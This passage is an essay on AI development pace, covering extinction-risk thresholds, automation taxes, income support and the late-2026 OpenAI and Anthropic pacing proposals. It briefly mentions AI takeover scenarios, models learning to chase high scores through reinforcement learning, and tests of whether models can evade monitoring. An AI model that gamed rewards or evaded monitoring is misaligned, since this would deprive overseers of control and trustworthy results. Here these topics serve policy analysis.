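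Their figures for γ above 1 are probably too low. They measure consumption against the minimum a person needs to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. By that standard, people are already so close to the maximum possible enjoyment that growth can add almost nothing. Yet people in the poorest countries survive on about a fiftieth of American living standards. If the minimum were a fiftieth of today's consumption, the acceptable risk at γ = 1.5 would be about 9% instead of 0.28%.

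Growiec and Prettner's case for spending more on safety is less sensitive to that choice. Even with γ at 1, which makes people relatively willing to gamble, they calculate that society should give up 87.5% of its consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. If the minimum is a fiftieth, the share is still about 75%. The world actually spends close to 0% of its output on AI safety.

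### People who are not yet born

In an interview about Bostrom's paper, the journalist Steven Levy pointed out that if AI killed everyone, nobody else would ever be born. According to Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*, Bostrom replied that he had been very concerned about that but was asking what would be best for people now alive. In an introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he planned a second analysis aimed at minimising extinction risk but left it out because the paper was already long.

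Counting future people could change the answer completely. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another million years. A 50-year delay would give up one part in 20,000 of that future, so it would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.005 percentage points. Bostrom himself made a similar argument in 2003.

Jones's model includes future generations, and giving them more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7% to 3% if AI does not lengthen lives. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too. But Jones compares using the AI now with never using it. If people could wait and get the same treatments at a lower risk, later generations would lose very little from the delay.

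Bostrom notes that we could read the risk in his models as the expected share of people who would die. Under the person-affecting view, his simple rule therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people, as long as the survivors get 1,400 years of life. Most people would find the second option monstrous, even though it would leave some people alive to have children. Jones acknowledges that his own model also treats these two kinds of risk alike and that many people would not.

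One reply is that deliberately killing most people is worse than allowing a dangerous technology, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. That difference might explain why the certain deaths seem worse, but it does not make a 97% chance of extinction more acceptable.

The person-affecting view has some merit. Governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people centuries from now, and some philosophers doubt that creating a happy person benefits anyone. But many living people care whether humanity survives, and Bostrom's models leave out this concern. He does consider people's concern for their relatives, and argues that a grandmother's wish for a safer world for her grandchildren roughly cancels out their wish for her to live longer.

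### Do people want a thousand years?

Bostrom's simple rule makes 1,000 years of life worth 25 times as much as 40. Few people seem to think that way. Bostrom says that hardly anyone would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once.

To allow for this, he values a life of *T* years at *T* to the power 0.74, a typical figure from health economists' studies of how people value length of life. That makes 1,400 years worth 14 times as much as 40, instead of 35 times. But a person with these preferences would still accept a 40% risk of immediate death to double their remaining life, which is not much more cautious than accepting the coin flip. The table uses the same type of formula for people with other attitudes to risk.

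| Largest risk of death a person would accept to double their remaining life | Largest risk they would accept for 1,400 years instead of 40 |
|---|---|
| 50% (all years count equally) | 97% |
| 40% (Bostrom's figure) | 93% |
| 10% | 42% |
| 1% | 5% |

Someone who would take a 10% risk for another 40 years of life might accept a substantial risk from superintelligence, but someone who would take only a 1% risk should accept very little. Studies of ordinary lifespans may not show much about how people would value centuries of life.

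In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that most people would risk an AI apocalypse for a much longer life. He expects that the average person, if asked what chance of apocalypse would be worth accepting in order to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd and would not answer 95%, or even 1%. This is a guess, and people might change their minds if a treatment existed. But a calculation meant to serve people's interests should at least take account of what they say they want.

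### Consent

Häggström criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He thinks the developers of superintelligence need something like the permission a surgeon needs from a patient. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he proposes requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

Defenders of speed could answer that people who die while others wait have not consented to the delay either. They would be right, so neither choice can satisfy everyone. But exposing people to a risk is not quite the same as delaying a treatment. We do not normally let a doctor expose healthy people to a deadly risk without their consent, even when the experiment might save many patients who will otherwise die. This would be especially hard to justify for a young person who had little to gain for decades.

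Häggström also objects that Bostrom can defend a fast launch and then say that he was only exploring one moral view. Bostrom's paper states its limits clearly, but it ends with practical advice based on calculations that exclude future people and consent. A company under pressure to move fast could easily quote that advice without the limits.

### Other ways to live longer

If people could get much longer lives without superintelligence, they would have less reason to risk launching it. The highest risk acceptable under the simple rule would fall from 97% to 86% if other research could give everyone 200 years of life, and to 50% if it could give them 700.

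Medical progress could have a larger effect on when to launch superintelligence. In Bostrom's example, people who became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years might reasonably wait 50 years to launch, because their risk of dying in that time would be lower than their current risk over ten years. He adds that the medical breakthrough could come from AI built for particular tasks. A system that only predicted how molecules behave, like those that drug companies already use, would be much less likely than a superintelligence to take over the world.

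But such a breakthrough may not come soon, because trials of drugs against ageing would take a long time. Bostrom thinks death rates are more likely to rise than fall in the period just before superintelligence, because AI could make it easier to build new weapons or start a war.

### How the limits compare with estimates of the risk

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), a paper on whether rival countries might agree to stop, reports that the median forecast for human extinction is often around 5%. It also cites data from more than 2,700 researchers, 38% to 51% of whom saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar disaster. Growiec and Prettner list estimates by leading figures in AI that range from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun, a computer scientist) to above 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who wants a worldwide ban).

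They also show how modest disagreements about each step can lead to very different totals. In their account, disaster requires very capable AI to arrive (probability *p*₁) and to take over important decisions (*p*₂). Its goals must then either conflict with human interests from the start (*p*₃) or go wrong later in a way that people cannot correct (*p*₄). The total is

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × (*p*₃ + (1 − *p*₃) × *p*₄)

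If each of the four probabilities is 50%, the overall probability is 19%. If they are 90%, 95%, 90% and 90%, it is 85%. Nobody has a reliable way to measure any of the four.

A 5% risk would be well within Bostrom's limits and within Jones's limits for AI that halves the death rate, but it would be too high if AI brought only faster growth and γ were 2 or more. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mainly on AI greatly extending people's lives, and on people valuing the extra years enough to gamble for them. Doubts about both can together lower the acceptable risk a great deal. Suppose there is a 10% chance that success brings 1,400 years of life, that it otherwise brings 60, and that people would accept at most a 10% risk of death to double their remaining lives. The limit then falls from 97% to 11%.

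A risk below the limit may not be worth taking today, because the limit compares launching now with never launching. Suppose the risk were 5% and safety research could cut it by a fifth each year. At the world's present death rate, the best wait under Bostrom's formula would be a little over two years, and counting future generations would make it much longer.

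## How fast should change go if the cost is disruption?

A society that grows quickly can compensate many of the people whom the growth hurts, whereas nobody could compensate the victims of an extinction. At 1.5% productivity growth, roughly the American rate after the 2008 financial crisis, living standards double in 47 years. At 3%, the rate at the peak of the 1990s internet boom, they double in 24, according to Project Syndicate's *How Much AI-Driven Productivity Growth Do We Want?* (2026), an opinion article. After ten years the faster economy has about 16% more income. If the change that sped it up had halved the pay of one worker in ten, fully compensating those workers would take about a quarter of that extra income.

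The article argues that even 5% or 6% growth would clearly be worth the disruption, because rich countries now have safety nets and widespread education that Britain lacked in the 1790s. It concedes that many people in America's Rust Belt would have preferred slower growth in recent decades, but suggests that few would go back to the 1970s. That is probably true, though most of the people making that choice today were not hurt by the change. The United States also had a safety net throughout the China shock, yet displaced factory workers never made up their losses.

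### Taxing machines while workers adjust

Several economists have calculated how much a government should slow automation for the sake of the workers it displaces. They mostly study a temporary tax on the machines.

*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) starts from an estimate that American workers in routine jobs, such as data entry, moved to other kinds of work at a rate of only 2.7% a year. At that rate, half of them would still be in the old job after 26 years. Once a machine can do an hour of a clerk's work for $20, no firm will pay the clerk more than $20. A 10% tax raises the machine's cost to $22, so the clerk can earn up to $22. The tax also deters firms from buying some machines that were barely worth the money, but society loses little by going without those.

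Lehr and Restrepo find that automation cut the incomes of affected workers by 12% between 1985 and 2000, and that those incomes did not recover until about 2025. Over their lifetimes, these workers lost the equivalent of 1% to 3% of their well-being, and a temporary tax on automation would have removed the loss. Workers who competed with Chinese imports lost 9.5% to 12%, and a similar tax on those imports would still have left them almost 9% worse off.

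The tax is better than slower invention because it raises revenue. If engineers had made less progress and the machine cost $22 an hour to run without the tax, the clerk would still earn $22, but the extra $2 would be spent on running the machine. With the tax, the government collects that $2 and can share it out. Lehr and Restrepo find no gain from slowing technical progress, even when there is no tax. If disruption were the only worry about AI, this would be a reason to tax its use and let research continue.

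Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, add that displaced workers often cannot borrow. A clerk who loses her job may expect to earn nearly as much again in five years, but a bank won't lend against those future earnings, so she may fall behind on her rent now. Firms weigh this year's profits against later ones at the market rate of interest, ignoring that a dollar lost this year hurts her far more than a dollar lost later. Beraja and Zorzi conclude that a government should slow automation even if it does not care about inequality, so that automation reaches its halfway point after 22 years instead of 16.

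The gains are small. Displaced workers would gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption, while other current workers would lose 0.19% and future workers 0.08%. Beraja and Zorzi put the overall gain at 0.20%, down from 4% in a 2022 draft, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on details of the model.

*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) makes a case for taxing robots temporarily. The tax office knows what people earn but not what kind of work they do, so if it pays generous benefits to everyone on a machinist's income, an engineer could work a few hours a week and claim them too. Robots make this problem worse by raising engineers' pay and lowering machinists'. A tax on robots narrows the pay gap, which lets the government be more generous to the machinists. Once the workers who trained before the robots arrived have retired, the best tax is zero, because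 younger people could have chosen another occupation. Later governments would be tempted to keep the tax anyway, and young people who expected that would have less reason to train for something else.

| Model | Best tax on the machines | How it ends | What the case for it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehr and Restrepo | 7.5% to 10% in the first decade | Still at least 1% after 35 years | Government cannot identify the displaced and pay them directly |
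| Beraja and Zorzi | 5%, rising to 7% over a decade | About zero after 25 years | Displaced workers cannot borrow enough |
| Rebelo and colleagues | 5.1%, 2.2% and 0.6% in successive decades | Zero after 30 years | Workers cannot change occupation once they have started work |

These taxes work better when machines improve slowly. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the cost of using a machine instead of a person has been falling by about 3.6% a year. At that rate, a 10% tax would delay the point at which a machine becomes cheaper than a person by a little over two and a half years. If the cost of AI halved every year, the same tax would delay it by about seven weeks, and a delay of two and a half years would require a tax of about 470%. Firms also spend time and money fitting AI into their work, which slows adoption more than the price of the AI does.

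All of these models also assume that people can move to other jobs, or at least that their children can train for them. If AI took over most office work within ten years, a tax that gave a 45-year-old clerk more time would help her less, because the jobs she might have moved to would be disappearing too.

The United States currently does the opposite of what the models imply. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, argue that it taxes labour too heavily compared with equipment, so firms automate more than is good for society. They estimate that the best mix of taxes would raise employment by about 4%. A government could remove this bias without deciding how fast AI should go.

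### Wage insurance, cash and shared ownership

Lehr and Restrepo accept that paying displaced workers directly would be better than taxing machines, if governments could identify those workers. Beraja and Zorzi estimate that topping up each displaced worker's wages by a total of about $20,000 would do as much good as their tax. For ten million workers that comes to $200 billion, less than 1% of what the United States produces in a year but far more than it has budgeted for its own scheme of this kind.

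That scheme was part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for people who lost jobs to foreign competition. Workers aged 50 or over who took a new job at lower pay could claim half the difference for two years, up to $10,000 in total. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive (2024) compared people who lost their jobs just before and just after they became old enough to qualify. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The extra taxes they paid and the benefits they did not need more than covered the cost. Congress nevertheless let the programme lapse for new applicants in 2022.

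A Canadian trial of wage insurance in the 1990s was less encouraging. Researchers chose displaced workers at random and offered them three-quarters of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. The offer raised the share in full-time work by about four percentage points, but the effect soon faded. Many workers could not find a suitable job in time, and wage insurance pays nothing to people who cannot find work.

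Cash payments do not appear to make most people stop working, at least for sums up to $1,000 a month. From 2020 to 2023, the research group OpenResearch gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month and gave a comparison group $50 a month. The people who got the larger sum worked a little over an hour a week less than the comparison group, and their income excluding the payments was about $1,500 a year lower. Finland gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month for two years from 2017. They worked slightly more than other unemployed people and reported less stress.

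But everyone in these trials knew that the money would stop, and they lived in economies where most people still had jobs. Cost is another problem, since giving every American adult $12,000 a year would take about $3.2 trillion, or a tenth of GDP. The economy would add that much in five years at 2% growth and in one year at 10%, so a payment that looks unaffordable now might be easy to afford if the optimists are right about growth.

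Workers might prefer to delay heavy taxes on the owners of machines. In *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, Atolia, Holland and Kreamer (2024) model workers who can vote to set taxes and pay themselves a basic income. These workers keep capital taxes low while automation is spreading, because more investment raises their wages, and raise those taxes later. Real voters might reasonably doubt that the later increase would ever come.

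Shared ownership is an answer to that doubt, because people would already hold a stake when the profits arrived. Alaska has put part of its oil revenue into a fund since the 1970s and paid every resident a yearly dividend from it since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent years. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce employment overall, though more people worked part-time. But politicians can still reduce the payments, and since 2016 Alaska's have often paid out less than the original formula required in order to fill gaps in the state budget.

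Giving every American adult a stake large enough to live on, at $12,000 a year from a 4% return, would take a fund of about $80 trillion, or roughly two and a half times annual GDP. Norway's oil fund, the largest of its kind, holds about $2 trillion for 5.6 million people and took three decades to build. To share AI profits with its citizens this way, a government would do best to buy shares before their prices reflected those profits, but it would lose money if the profits never came.

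### Adopting slowly in order to learn

All of this helps with losses that money can repair. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly to adopt a technology that might do irreversible harm. In their example, schools come to rely on chatbots and then discover that pupils learn less, when it may be too late to take the chatbots away.

In their example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it arrives after 20 years on average. Each year without a disaster is slight evidence that none is coming, so the estimated chance falls to about 8% after 20 such years and about 3% after 40. The best plan is therefore to use the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do least damage, and to add the others as confidence grows. The table applies their formula to two cases.

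| | Technology adds 0.6 points to yearly growth | Technology adds 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|
| First sector adopts | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Half of all sectors have adopted | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| Every sector has adopted | Year 43 | Year 59 |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, adoption of a technology that promises more growth starts earlier but takes longer to spread. They assume that a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster growth increases the possible damage. Faster growth also makes a delay matter less, because most of the benefit comes far in the future and a late start loses only a small part of it.

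These waits follow from severe assumptions. The model assumes that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, that a disaster causes damage worth one to five times the output of each sector using it, and that half of the sectors cannot switch back. When the damage is smaller than a sector's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. Most job losses probably do less damage than that, so the model supports caution about AI-run power grids, for example, more than about AI accountants. It also requires growth to stay below the 4% rate at which people discount the future, so it doesn't cover the growth that Amodei and other optimists expect.

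The model also assumes that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024) argues that if people mostly discover harms through use, a government may do better to speed up adoption and deal with problems as they appear, especially if it can reverse course. Schools would probably learn more from trying chatbots in a hundred classrooms than from waiting ten years. This objection is strong for harms that show up quickly in small trials, but weaker for disinformation, which might do little damage until most people were using the technology.

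Without regulation, firms would adopt the technology too soon because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it first in the wrong sectors. For example, AI-made disinformation could ruin a democracy and still make money for a social media company. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology at rates that differ by sector, or a simpler rule that lets low-risk sectors adopt it freely and keeps it out of the riskiest ones until it has a longer track record.

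### Could medicine go faster while the rest goes slower?

A government could try to speed up medicine and hold AI back in other sectors, which would be attractive if most people want cures quickly but would rather their jobs changed slowly.

Some medical advances could reach patients sooner without new AI. Approving trials faster and accepting substitute measures for outcomes that are slow to appear would speed the arrival of drugs that already exist, and would threaten few people's jobs. OpenAI notes that in early 2025 a group of American hospitals and laboratories made a gene-editing treatment for a single baby in six months. Public money can also pay for work that companies neglect because their rivals would share the benefit, such as the project on bone density.

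AI built for biology is the next step. OpenAI cites a 2025 study in which researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45% to 49% more experimentally measured protein structures than comparable colleagues. Better researchers may have adopted it sooner, so AlphaFold may not explain the whole difference. Such models can take little computing power to train. DeepMind said that AlphaFold 2 needed a few weeks on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors, a tiny fraction of what a general-purpose model uses. A government could afford many projects of that size. Isomorphic Labs' two large funding rounds total $2.7 billion, about 6% of what the US National Institutes of Health spends in a year.

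The main objection is that the same general models, revenue and computing power drive medicine and everything else. According to OpenAI, about 200,000 people a week use ChatGPT for advanced work in the life sciences, and about three-quarters of them use it to find, summarise and compare research papers. OpenAI also describes a patient with a rare bone cancer whose team used ChatGPT to research unfamiliar fields and write code that combined his scans, blood tests and gene data. A model trained only on proteins could not have done this work. Amodei's virtual biologist, which plans experiments and invents methods, would be about as general as an AI can be, and it could do most office jobs too.

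Medical AI and office AI also depend on the same investment. Companies build data centres mainly because they expect to sell AI to offices and consumers, and drug research uses the same chips and the same improvements in training. If governments held back the office products, investors would put less into the general models that biologists rely on.

Governments could still control where people use a general model, even if they can't build one that is good only at medicine. A company could offer its strongest model to hospitals and research laboratories first and to other customers a year or two later. Patients would lose little from the delay. The arrangement would be hard to police, because a drug company also has lawyers, accountants and marketing staff who would like to use the model. Competitors abroad might also sell to everyone from the start.

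Biology is an awkward choice for special treatment because it is among the fields where misuse could do the most damage, so a rule that kept AI out of the riskiest sectors might keep it out of virology first. Governments could license particular laboratories, as they already do for work with dangerous germs, but the licences would have to be much stricter than those for a tool that only reads X-rays.

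Even partial success would make it less harmful to wait for the rest. Bostrom observes that people who expected medicine to slow their ageing soon could reasonably wait decades longer for superintelligence. Trial reform, public data and specialised models look worth pursuing whatever happens to general AI, but they would probably make particular drugs available sooner rather than produce a century of progress in a decade.

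### What people say they want

Most Americans say they want AI to slow down. The AP-NORC poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published in October 2026, found that 64% of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Opinion was similar in 2023, when 72% of voters in a survey for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, preferred slower development and 8% preferred faster.

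People seem to make an exception for medicine. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about two-thirds of Americans accepted at least a small role for AI in developing new medicines, while far fewer wanted it to advise people on religion or love. That supports going faster in medicine than elsewhere, though accepting a small role for AI is much weaker than asking for a crash programme.

Polls like these leave out the drawbacks of slowing down. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might change their mind if slowing down meant a cancer drug arriving five years later, or might feel more strongly if their own job were at risk. Many of the same people use AI every week, which is consistent with their view because one person giving up a chatbot does not slow the industry down. Opinion surveys also exclude people who are not yet adults, who would live with the results longest.

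### The proposals of late 2026

AI companies began proposing their own limits in autumn 2026. In September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models. AI development did not clearly slow. In November, METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

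On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the leading companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human ability. The companies would raise these limits as safeguards improved and people became more capable, and each company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing a limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They argue that even an AI that shared human values might be beyond anyone's control if nobody could understand it. Altman added that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it was comfortable letting AI become, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports.

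OpenAI wants to set the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that always gave the right next piece a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a better predictor would score lower. Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures on 22 November. GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began solving long-standing mathematical problems one after another, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

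Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for doing tasks well, which can make it far more capable without changing the loss. The table gives figures for OpenAI's models from ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, with scores on an index that combines many tests of ability.

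| Model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warns that companies could game the measure, and that a limit on the first stage alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase high scores instead of doing what people want. Kaplan would rather combine several checks, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the companies. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity should be only one of several measurements, so the two disagree mostly about how much to rely on it.

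Kaplan also wants companies to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. On 30 November, Amodei had proposed a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. Amodei's plan also calls for outside tests that could block the release of an unsafe model. Anthropic says it will voluntarily wait 14 days, and it has postponed training its next large model from November to January.

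A waiting period of this kind would fit well with putting medicine first. Anthropic's rule covers only research that would make future models more capable, so it would not stop scientists from using a new model for cancer research during the wait. A limit on perplexity would hold back all general models, including the ones biologists use.

Neither company's plan is easy to check from outside. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI has not said where the first limit would be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the software engineer's blog Tech Trenches, similarly complains that outsiders can't verify Anthropic's delay because only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start training. It also notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first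 call to slow down. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race by racing to build superintelligence while setting a good example on safety.

OpenAI's leaders have a fair answer to some of this. They say that their September pause put them at a competitive disadvantage and that they could not know whether rivals were being as careful, so they want common rules. An agreement among companies would still depend on each keeping its word when a competitor seemed about to pull ahead. Amodei's plan, which relies on law, looks more likely to hold for American companies, though other countries would need to pass similar laws.

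Both plans aim to keep AI under control, and neither links the permitted pace to how many people are losing work. A model no more capable than today's could keep replacing clerks and translators while staying below every limit. The delays are also very short compared with a working life. If a company built a much stronger model every six months and had to pause work on the next one for 90 days each time, the gap between models would grow to about nine months. An office worker who needed three years to retrain would see four new models in that time instead of six.
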